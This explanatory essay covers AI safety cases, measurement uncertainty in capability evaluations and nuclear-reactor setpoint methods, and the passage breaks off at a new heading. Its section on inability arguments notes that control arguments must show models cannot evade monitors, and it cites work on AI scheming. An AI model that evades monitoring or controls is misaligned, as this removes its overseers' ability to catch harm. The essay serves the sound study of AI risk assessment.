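# Evaluation thresholds and measurement uncertainty in AI safety cases

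## Safety cases, thresholds and measurement error

A safety case is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, usually before a major decision such as restarting a reactor. A regulator or other reviewer then checks the reasoning for flaws. Since 2024, researchers and several developers have proposed using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

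Much of the evidence in a safety case for an AI model is test scores, which the developer compares with thresholds. Whether a score of 12% is safely below a limit of 20% depends on how many times the developer ran the test, how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, why the limit is 20%, and how much harm a model scoring just under 20% could do.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what must hold for the system to be safe enough), arguments that the objectives hold, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case applies). The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A list of the tests a developer ran does not meet that standard, because the developer still has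 to explain why passing them shows that the system is safe enough.

Nuclear inspectors in the UK use a similar scheme. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2022) gives a sample top-level claim that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it at normal power for a set number of years. Because "safe" and "current condition" are vague, the plant's operator breaks the claim into narrower subclaims that together must amount to the original, and keeps dividing them until a particular document can support each one. The arguments are the reasoning that connects these levels. On this view, evidence "has no value unless it is appropriately linked to a claim".

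Writers of AI safety cases are most tempted to skip the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to an example in the *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is followed by evidence with no argument in between. When the evidence is a score, the writers must also argue that the test tasks resemble real attacks, and that a model which fails the tasks would fail at the attacks too.

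### History

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. *Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated earlier legislation. Today's site licences require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules, until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies think about safety as a whole. Barrell (1992), who headed the offshore division of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, described how safety case regulations for oil and gas installations were drafted after Lord Cullen's inquiry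 into the Piper Alpha platform disaster. An article in the British health-service journal HSJ adds that these industries did not consider a good safety record sufficient, since a good outcome can happen "by design or by luck".

A safety case can also go badly wrong, as it did for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled his inquiry's findings that the manufacturers took four years over the aircraft's safety case, that hardly anyone at its home base knew the document existed, and that it left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. He called the result "paper safety". One of his remedies was that a safety case should argue that the risks are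 under control, and list where they are not, instead of trying to prove that the system is safe, because an author who sets out to prove that will tend to find that it is.

Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge as much, while noting that most practitioners consider them effective.

The AI literature on safety cases starts in earnest with *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), and a paper by Buhl and colleagues later that year. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, criticise much of this work. They found no formal peer review for any of the AI safety-case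 papers they list, and they object that the arguments mostly begin when the model is finished. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions its makers took over years, and test flights are one step among many. A developer who starts a safety case at deployment has fewer such decisions to cite and must rely more on test scores.

### Four quantities

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new model that it worries could help people break into computer networks. The decision involves four quantities. The figures here are invented.

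| Quantity | What it is | In the example | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable level of harm | How likely a given harm may be before it is unacceptable | A 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack costing over $1 billion | Value judgement |
| Capability threshold | The level of real ability at which the model needs stronger safeguards | Can break into a well-defended company network without expert help | Prediction about the world |
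| Pass mark | The score taken to show which side of the capability threshold the model is on | 20% of a set of simulated break-ins | Prediction about the test, plus a value judgement |
| Measured score | What the model got | 12% | Measurement |

Experiments cannot settle how much harm is tolerable. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% over a deployment window as their example, for catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. For a one-year window, the second threshold is 10,000 times as high as the first. The figures reflect different tolerances, or perhaps just different choices of example. Feakins and colleagues leave the decision to stakeholders, including regulators, users and developers. *Open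 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats setting criteria for acceptable risk as a separate step from estimating the risk. Clymer and colleagues add a constraint borrowed from aviation, that the acceptable probability of an outcome should be lower the worse the outcome is.

The capability threshold expresses that tolerance as a limit on what a model can do. It rests on the prediction that a model below this level, released in this way, will keep the harm within the tolerable range. That depends on how many people would misuse the model, what they could already do without it and how good the defences are, none of which is a property of the model. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, experts set the "red lines" and the developer reports how it consulted them. They also insist that a developer must both show that its model stays under the thresholds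 in its own framework and argue that models under those thresholds are safe enough to deploy. If the experts set the line too high, even a perfect measurement of the model's ability will not establish that it is safe to deploy.

Nobody observes a model's real ability directly, so the pass mark has to be a separate quantity. The developer in the example predicts that a model capable of breaking into a real company network would solve at least 20% of the simulated break-ins. That prediction could be wrong, because the simulations might leave out something that real intruders rely on, such as talking an employee into giving up a password. A model could be very good at that and still solve only 12% of the simulated break-ins.

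### Kinds of error

The measured score is the only one of the four numbers that comes from running the model, and it could easily have been different. Suppose the testers drew 25 tasks at random from a large pool and the model solved three of them, for a score of 12%. Another draw of 25 might have produced two successes, or six. This variation is called random error, and it would average out if the testers repeated the test enough times.

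A confidence bound is the usual way to allow for such scatter. It is a limit computed so that, over repeated tests, it lies on the safe side of the true value a stated share of the time. For three successes in 25 independent tasks, the standard exact calculation gives an upper 95% bound of about 28%. The developer therefore cannot rule out, at that level of confidence, that the model would solve more than 20% of the whole pool. Had the testers run 100 tasks and seen 12 successes, the score would still be 12%, but the bound would fall to about 19%, just inside the limit. (The 95% describes the procedure: testers who always compute the bound this way will find the true rate at or below it in at least 95% of tests. It is not a 95% probability that this particular model is under the bound.)

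Systematic error is a bias in one direction, and repeating the same test does not remove it. Suppose the testers gave the model clumsy software tools, and a skilled user with better ones could get it to solve 24% of the tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the testers would have a score very close to 12% and a bound barely above it, but they would still underestimate what the model can do for that user. The difference between a model's test performance and what a skilled user could get it to do is the elicitation gap. The confidence bound does not cover this gap because it is calculated only for the test conditions.

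Either kind of error can lead to a false pass, which clears a model whose real ability is above the capability threshold, or a false alarm, which flags a model whose real ability is below it. Because these definitions depend on real ability rather than the pass mark, the model that scores 12% on simulated break-ins but can talk passwords out of employees may be a false pass even if its score has no random error.

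Lowering the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false alarms. At 10% instead of 20%, the developer would have flagged the model in the example, but would also flag more harmless models. A false alarm burdens the developer with delay and unnecessary safeguards, whereas the public bears much of the harm from a false pass. Choosing a pass mark therefore involves a value judgement as well as a prediction about the test. Nuclear engineers face a similar choice when they set a protection system to act some distance short of the limit in their safety analysis to allow for instrument error.

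### Inability arguments

The damage from a wrong score depends on what else supports the safety case. Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could cause one but control measures prevent it (control), that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). They expect developers to move through the types in roughly that order as models become more powerful.

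Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments, which are arguments that a model could not cause a given harm even if nobody tried to stop it. A developer might in theory support such an argument with an understanding of how the model works inside, but they write that in practice the support usually comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a task and how well.

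Clymer and colleagues set out the standard form of the argument in six premises, paraphrased here:

1. A red team, a group of experts playing the attacker, has found the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it specifically to do them.
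4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the deployment lasts, even as it learns or the developer modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and models it stands in for.

Only the third premise reports a score. The others are reasons the score matters, and any of them can fail without changing the score. Clymer and colleagues single out the sixth as hard to justify, because users will build software around the model in ways the red team never thought of. They suggest either arguing that improvements from such software will be too small to matter, or monitoring for them and reassessing. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues instead leave a margin for a year of expected progress in prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must write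 a new safety case. It is harder to work out how doubts about several premises combine into doubt about the conclusion, and multiplying a few probabilities together does not necessarily give the right answer.

An argument from safeguards depends less on an accurate capability score than an inability argument does. A developer making a control argument can assume that the model is able to do serious harm and base the case on monitoring and restricted access. If testers have underestimated the model's skill at, say, weapons design, the argument may well still hold, because the developer never assumed that the model lacked that skill. An inability argument does not rely on safeguards, so if the model is actually above the capability threshold, nothing else in the argument limits the harm.

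Control arguments are also vulnerable to measurement error, though less so. Clymer and colleagues point out that a control argument still has to show that users and models cannot get around the controls, which takes the same form of reasoning as an inability argument. A developer can underestimate a model's skill at evading a monitor just as it can underestimate its skill at breaking into networks. But a developer with only an inability argument is more exposed, because its decision to release rests on the test result alone. It therefore needs to establish when a score under a threshold justifies the claim that a deployment is safe enough.

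## How nuclear plants set a trip point below a limit

Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on a narrower version of this problem. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down, or starts equipment such as emergency pumps, when a measured pressure, temperature or water level reaches a chosen value. Because the instrument may read low, engineers set that value short of the limit in the safety analysis. Most of the method consists of calculating the size of this margin.

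The American method comes from ISA 67.04.01, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, endorsed the 2018 edition without exceptions in Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). Operators do not have to follow the guide, but they must show that any other method they use satisfies the regulations.

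### Drifting instruments and mismatched settings

The early problem was drift, the slow change in an instrument's calibration over time. A channel set to trip at 98 may trip at 99 a year later. One commenter in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) cited operators' reports from January 1972 to June 1973, in which the most frequent abnormal occurrence was a setpoint drifting outside its permitted limits. ISA formed a subcommittee on setpoint drift in 1975, and its work became the standard, according to the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft revision of the guide (DG-1141) that the NRC later abandoned.

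Inconsistent methods caused further problems. The NRC reports that some operators allowed too little for drift and for changes in surrounding conditions, and that their setpoints may have let plants run outside the limits in their licences. When operators began formal programmes to fix this, they found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineers' calculations. Many older plants also had limits that were not based on a consistent analysis of how the instruments behaved. The guide does not give the number of plants affected or mention any resulting accidents, so it is hard to tell how dangerous these errors were.

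### From the safety limit to the setpoint

US regulations define a safety limit as a limit on an important process variable that protects the physical barriers holding in radioactive material. Often no instrument can measure that variable. Fuel temperature has a safety limit, for example, but operators of today's pressurised water reactors cannot measure it, as the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents* explain. (These are draft replies to public comments, written around 2015. The NRC never issued them, and it later released them with a notice that they contain only their author's opinions.)

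Safety analysts deal with this by modelling accidents. They assume that protective action starts when something measurable, such as coolant pressure, reaches a set value called the analytical limit, and they show that the fuel then stays within its safety limit. There is usually some room between the analytical limit and real damage, but the draft replies advise against relying on it, because nobody has quantified it and a plant may behave unpredictably beyond the modelled conditions.

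The trip setpoint is the instrument reading at which engineers set the channel to act. (A channel, or loop, is the whole chain from the sensor through the electronics to the trip signal.) In the 2014 draft, NRC staff distinguished the setpoint from the "trippoint", the true value of the pressure or temperature when the channel trips:

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error

The setpoint is a fixed, known number, but the trippoint varies, and nobody can know it exactly, even during calibration. Engineers therefore choose a setpoint low enough that the trippoint will very probably fall below the analytical limit.

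How far the setpoint must be from the analytical limit depends on the total channel uncertainty, which the standard calls total loop uncertainty. For a variable that is dangerous when high, the highest permitted setpoint is the analytical limit minus this uncertainty. For one that is dangerous when low, such as the water level in a reactor, engineers add the uncertainty to the limit instead. They may then choose a setpoint even further from the limit.

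If the setpoint is too far from the limit, though, it falls within the range in which the plant normally runs, and the reactor shuts down for no reason. If the full allowance leaves too little room for normal operation, the draft recommends better instruments, more accurate test equipment or more frequent calibration. It strongly discourages cutting the allowance.

### Adding up the errors

The sensor is never perfectly accurate. Its calibration drifts between checks, and the equipment used to calibrate it has errors of its own. Heat, an earthquake or the harsh conditions of an accident can shift the reading, and digital equipment rounds it. Pressure may also keep rising while a large valve closes, so engineers must allow for such delays unless the safety analysis already includes them.

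For each type of random error, engineers estimate a range that they are 95% confident contains 95% of such errors. The industry calls this a 95/95 limit. When they have too little data, as they often do for earthquakes and accident conditions, under the 2018 standard they should instead use a bounding value and document why it is large enough.

Here is an invented example. The analytical limit is 100 units. The random terms are 1.0 for the sensor's accuracy, 0.8 for the effect of accident conditions and 0.6 for drift, and the calibration equipment is so accurate that its error is negligible. There is also a bias of 0.5, because the sensor sits at a point in the pipe where the pressure is always half a unit lower than at the point that matters. The calculation is:

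- combined random error: √(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = √2.00 ≈ 1.41
- total allowance: 1.41 + 0.5 = 1.91
- highest permitted setpoint: 100 − 1.91 = 98.09

Adding the three random terms directly would give 2.4 instead of 1.41, but this assumes that all three errors always reach their extremes together and in the same direction. Independent errors usually cancel each other in part. If each has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its range on the dangerous side, all three will do so at once only about one time in 64,000.

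The formula uses a square root because the variances of independent random quantities add. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, so the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. The same rule works for 95% ranges as long as every range covers the same number of standard deviations, because that number is then a common factor. The 2018 standard therefore requires engineers to express all the random terms as ranges covering the same number of standard deviations before combining them.

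Engineers add a bias in full because it does not cancel. If an engineer put the 0.5 bias under the square root with the other errors, the allowance would shrink to 1.50 and the setpoint would rise to 98.50. With normally distributed errors, the chance of tripping above the analytical limit would then be about 8% instead of 2.5%.

Random errors with a common cause cannot be combined with the square root either. If heat from an accident disturbed both the sensor and its electronics, the two errors might grow together. In the example, if the 1.0 and the 0.8 always rose and fell together, the calculation would have to treat them as a single term of 1.8. The allowance would rise to about 2.40 and the setpoint would fall to 97.60. Under the NRC draft, engineers could use the square root only for errors that are statistically independent and either follow a normal distribution or can be bounded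 by one. They were also expected to justify each decision to call an error random or a bias.

### Checking the setpoint again

A technician sets the channel at 98.09 and checks months later where it trips. The trip value measured at the start of this check is the as-found setpoint, and the value after any adjustment is the as-left setpoint. Engineers can judge the as-found setpoint in two ways.

The older method uses an allowable value, the highest as-found setpoint that still protects the analytical limit. The allowable value must leave room for the errors in the allowance that arise only during an accident, because they are absent from a routine check. Plants compute it in different ways. In the example, leaving room for the accident term and the bias would put it at 100 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 98.7.

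An allowable value can't be used to detect drift in the safe direction. A channel that the technician finds tripping at 97.2 is well under 98.7 and would protect the reactor. But it has moved by almost 0.9, and the engineers expected drift of no more than 0.6, so something may be wrong with the instrument. The second way of judging, the as-found tolerance, catches this because it limits how far a setpoint may move in either direction between checks. In 2006 the NRC told operators to use the as-found tolerance instead of the allowable value to judge whether a channel is working. A channel outside the tolerance needs an immediate evaluation before it goes back into service.

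The 2014 draft set the tolerance to include 95% of the changes expected from a healthy instrument, so about 5% of checks on healthy instruments would still fail. After a failed check, staff would have to judge whether the deviation was unusually large or kept recurring. They would also have to consider whether the instrument was fine and the original uncertainty calculation was wrong, so routine checks test the error estimates as well as the equipment.

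Overestimating the errors is safe when engineers compute the allowance below the analytical limit, but dangerous when they compute the as-found tolerance, because a wide tolerance can hide a failing instrument. A footnote in the 2018 standard, which the NRC quotes in the final guide, makes the same distinction.

Drift illustrates the conflict. A manufacturer might specify drift of 0.25% of an instrument's range per six months, while the plant calibrates the instrument every 24 months. If the drift keeps going in one direction, the four periods add up to 1%. If each period's drift is independent of the last, the total grows with the square root of the number of periods and is only 0.5%. The 2014 draft required straight addition. Michael Carroll of Duke Energy, a utility, objected in comments enclosed with Hutchins (2014), *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, that extrapolating a short-term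 figure over a long interval can produce excessive estimates, which would hide deterioration during checks.

The draft replies answered with a simple case. Drift of 1% a year and drift of 0.5% per six months could describe the same instrument, but scaling by the square root of time turns the second figure into 0.71% a year, almost 30% too low. This argument holds if drift is steady, and the replies accept that operators might justify another method with evidence about how a particular device behaves. Carroll's worry about hidden deterioration applies to the tolerance, where engineers can use a smaller estimate than for the allowance.

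If the 0.6 of drift in the invented example covered only six months and the plant calibrated every 24 months, the choice of formula would change the setpoint by almost a full unit. Straight addition would give a total allowance of 3.22, and the square-root formula would give 2.25. In the final guide, the NRC describes the disagreement and points to the standard's revised section on performance checks, but it doesn't prescribe either formula.

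### The dispute over 2.5% and 5%

The 1.41 in the example is a two-sided figure, meaning that 95% of the combined random errors lie between −1.41 and +1.41, and the other 5% are split equally above and below that range. Only errors on one side make the channel trip too late, so a setpoint of 98.09 leaves a 2.5% chance that the channel trips above the analytical limit.

If a 5% chance is acceptable, the allowance can be smaller. For a normal distribution, a one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.96 for the two-sided 95% range. The random part therefore falls from 1.41 to about 1.19, the allowance becomes 1.69 and the setpoint rises to 98.31. This leaves about 0.2 units more room for normal operation.

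NRC staff wrote in the 2014 draft that the 95/95 criterion results in a chance of no more than 2.5%. Hutchins, writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, replied that the established method allowed 5% and that the NRC had approved a document on that basis. He also argued that the error around a setpoint and the margin to the limit are separate matters. Engineers can know the exact size of the error and still choose to place the setpoint any number of standard deviations from the limit.

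GE Hitachi, a reactor supplier, objected that the stricter figure would barely improve protection and could cause many more spurious shutdowns. It cited the NRC's own statistics handbook, which recommends one-sided limits where a variable approaches a safety limit from one direction. NuScale, which designs small reactors, also raised concerns about unnecessary trips.

The draft replies denied that the NRC had ever required either probability. According to the replies, 2.5% followed from the standard, which told engineers to keep the setpoint below the limit by the full uncertainty. Because instrument errors go both ways, half of the largest errors would be harmless. The replies conceded that the NRC had accepted some one-sided setpoints in the past, and did not propose to reopen those cases.

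The draft replies also contain a calculation for a common arrangement in which a plant has four channels and acts when any two of them trip. Such a system acts too late only if at least three channels are late. The author estimated that moving to one-sided setpoints would make this about 7.85 times as likely, which is easy to reproduce. If p is the chance that one channel is late, and the channels are independent, the chance that three or four are late is:

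4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

That comes to about 1 in 16,300 when p is 2.5% and 1 in 2,100 when p is 5%. These are the chances each time the plant needs the trip, and they cover only measurement error. GE Hitachi could fairly call the change small for a single channel, and the author could fairly call the system's eightfold increase too large for "casual acceptance". The eightfold figure assumes that the channels err independently. If a shared cause made all four err together, the system would be late as often as a single channel, and the increase would be only twofold.

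Both sides had their statistics right, but they disagreed about whether the 95% should describe the share of all errors that fall inside the range or the chance that a channel trips in time. Hutchins was right that the first does not determine the second. The wording of the standard favoured the draft's author, but it cannot show that 2.5% is safe enough or that 5% is too risky. To decide that, someone has to weigh late trips against needless ones. A developer faces a similar trade-off when choosing a pass mark.

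The NRC never ruled on the figure. It stopped work on the 2014 draft because ISA was about to revise the standard. Representatives of GE Hitachi and Westinghouse, another supplier, took part in the revision. In August 2020 the NRC published a new draft, DG-1363, which endorsed the 2018 edition. The staff member who was the main writer of the 2014 draft disagreed with two aspects of the new one and filed a nonconcurrence, the NRC's formal procedure for staff dissent. One public commenter took the dissent as a wish for a stricter requirement. The NRC closed the case without changing the draft and later released the supporting papers.

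Revision 4 of the guide, issued in February 2021, settled the detailed procedure for calculating the allowance and kept the setpoint below the analytical limit by the full amount. But it gives no agreed probability, either 2.5% or 5%, that a channel will trip late. When a commenter repeated GE Hitachi's objection, the NRC answered that the ISA committee had addressed the company's concerns, and did not say which figure was correct. It told another commenter that 95/95 limits on each channel, together with redundant channels, give reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

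### What the method takes for granted

The allowance covers only measurement error. The percentages above leave out broken equipment and software faults, which make a failure more likely. They are also valid only if the analytical limit is right. The safety analysis establishes that limit, which the NRC treats as outside the scope of the setpoint standard.

Even for measurement error, the method needs a physical quantity to measure. Coolant pressure has a true value whether or not anyone reads the gauge, and the setpoint and the analytical limit refer to the same pressure in the same units, so engineers can subtract 1.91 from 100. A pass mark on a hacking test and a threshold for real hacking ability have no common scale.

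The method also needs calibration standards. A technician can apply a known pressure to a sensor and compare it with the reading. The technician's own equipment has been checked against more accurate equipment, in a chain that leads back to a national standard. Metrologists call this traceable calibration, and US quality rules require operators to control their measuring and test equipment for this reason. Such comparisons can reveal a sensor's bias. AI testers can't check a benchmark this way because they have no model whose ability has been certified.

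Finally, engineers need to know how the errors are distributed. The 2014 draft claimed that its 2.5% held whatever the shape of the distribution. Its defender later planned to correct this, because the figure holds only if errors are equally likely in both directions. Operators can check such assumptions for ordinary instruments against years of as-found readings. They have few measurements for earthquakes and severe accidents, so the 95/95 label may depend on an engineer's documented judgement about how large the error could be.

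## From tolerable harm to a capability threshold

Nuclear engineers calculate a setpoint from an analytical limit that safety analysts have already established. AI developers have no such limit, so they or a regulator must decide how much harm is tolerable and then work out how capable a model would have to be to cause that much.

### Risk criteria in numbers

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation begins with the probability of harm. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* give two figures for a person's annual risk of dying from an accident at a nuclear site: 1 in 10,000 (the Basic Safety Level) and 1 in 1,000,000 (the Basic Safety Objective). Inspectors expect a new plant to meet the Basic Safety Level. Once the risk is below the Basic Safety Objective, they need not press for improvements, but the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

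Each figure specifies an outcome, a person at risk, a period and a probability. An analyst may estimate the risk poorly, but everyone can agree on what it would mean for a plant to exceed the limit.

AI developers have published very little about how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had arrived at a tolerance. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds.

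Some companies did put numbers on severity. xAI wrote of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI of death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such an event could be before the risk became unacceptable. (The scores describe what the documents commit each company to, which may differ from what it does, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write one of the 12.)

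OpenAI has since adopted a second definition of severe harm, with a lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. The section on accepting risk commits OpenAI to considering the probability of harm and including safety margins, but doesn't give a probability.

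### Capability thresholds in words

Developers instead describe what a model would have to do to need stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the descriptions from three companies side by side. The table paraphrases their wording.

| Company and version | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
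| Anthropic, 3.2 (April 2026) | No threshold | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: significantly helps, say, expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |
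| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

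These policies change often. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 26 May 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 (2026) followed on 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to both that threshold and the one for AI research. OpenAI is rewriting its policy too, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

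OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to an ability, so testers need to find out whether the model can automate an attack. Google DeepMind's refers to an outcome, so testers also need to know how many people would use the model for attacks and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

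Whether a company has a threshold at all matters more than how the threshold is worded. In April 2026, OpenAI classified its GPT-5.5 model as High for cyber attacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better than GPT-5.5 at a simulated attack on a company network, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks.

Anthropic also found its own weapons thresholds hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues report that, in its document on Claude Opus 4.7, the company admitted it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. Read literally, the upper threshold already covered "many models", since they give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic argued that the literal reading did not capture the risks the company cared about and said it would probably revise the text, which it did the next month.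 A policy with a stated probability or amount of harm would at least have let outsiders check the revision against that figure.

OpenAI deals with some of the vagueness by putting the burden of proof on the developer. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model after internal evaluations and expert assessments. This rule reduces false passes but doesn't help to decide whether Critical is the right level.

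### Working back from harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed combining the two approaches. A company would first state how much risk is too much. It would use that figure, along with estimates of risk, to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They favour this route because a limit on risk reflects what people care about, but estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable to base a release decision on.

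An unreliable estimate is better used for choosing a threshold than for deciding a release, even though its error carries over into the threshold. A company chooses a threshold less often, with more time for outside experts to challenge the assumptions, and it can leave a margin for error. It also chooses the threshold before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

Anterola and colleagues attempt this middle step for cyber attacks. They divide attacks into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and for each pathway they multiply three quantities:

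expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences. The total is the harm that AI adds per year.

They use $500 billion a year as the baseline cost of cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who surveyed 27 earlier figures and combined UK and US crime surveys with data on security spending. It includes the cost of defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best read as a lower bound because most cybercrime goes unreported.

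One of the ten pathways is phishing for login details. The baseline assumes 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. Anterola and colleagues then suppose that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Over all ten pathways the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

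Hardly any of the detailed figures come from data. The $500 billion has an outside source, but the authors chose the attempts, success rates and costs in the ten pathways to add up to it. The extra attempts and most of the success rates with AI are also their own priors, meaning starting assumptions that they expect others to replace with evidence. For attacks on large companies they use a success rate of 60%, because Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks. When they multiply the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, they get 8.4% for the same quantity, and they don't resolve this sevenfold difference.

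The next table shows how the total moves. The last three rows apply the paper's formula to inputs that its authors did not try.

| Assumption changed | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI-assisted defence prevents half of the added harm from low-skill attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Success rate against large companies of 20%, as for GPT-5.5 | $55.9 billion |
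| Success rate against large companies of zero | $49.9 billion |
| A tenth as many extra attempts | $6.8 billion |
| A tenth as many extra attempts and a baseline of $100 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Existing attackers on the six less advanced pathways also succeed at the higher rates | about $164 billion |

The calculation counts only the attempts that AI adds, so it leaves out any change in how often criminals who were already sending phishing emails succeed. In practice many of them would use the model too, and the last row corrects for this.

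Anterola and colleagues limit their strong claim to public release, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year for any baseline in the interval. The claim also holds with the better defences and lower success rates in the table, but they do not test it with fewer extra attempts. With a low baseline and a tenth of the extra attempts, the added harm is barely above $1 billion, and no data rule out that combination.

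The $1 billion figure comes from California's law on frontier AI, which applies it to a single incident, whereas the model adds up a year of mostly small thefts. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses the figure only as a rough reference. An expected total also counts a million thefts of $1,000 the same as one $1 billion attack. Anyone who thinks, as Clymer and colleagues do, that worse outcomes should have lower acceptable probabilities needs a separate limit for catastrophes.

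The total hardly depends on how capable the model is, which is a bigger problem for setting a threshold. A model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime. If the limit were $1 billion, no level of skill at breaking into company networks would keep the total below it.

The calculation does give a threshold if it covers only the two pathways for attacks on large companies. For those, it uses 7,500 extra attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success, so the added harm is $30 billion times the success rate. That harm stays under $1 billion only if the success rate is below about 3.3%. The threshold is 17% with the low baseline and 1.7% with the high one, so tenfold uncertainty about harm makes the capability threshold uncertain by the same factor. These percentages are success rates in real attacks,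 which no test measures directly.

The paper's proposed cyber trigger depends on completing the simulated attack, not on the dollar figures. The model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter and who might be able to supply better ones.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

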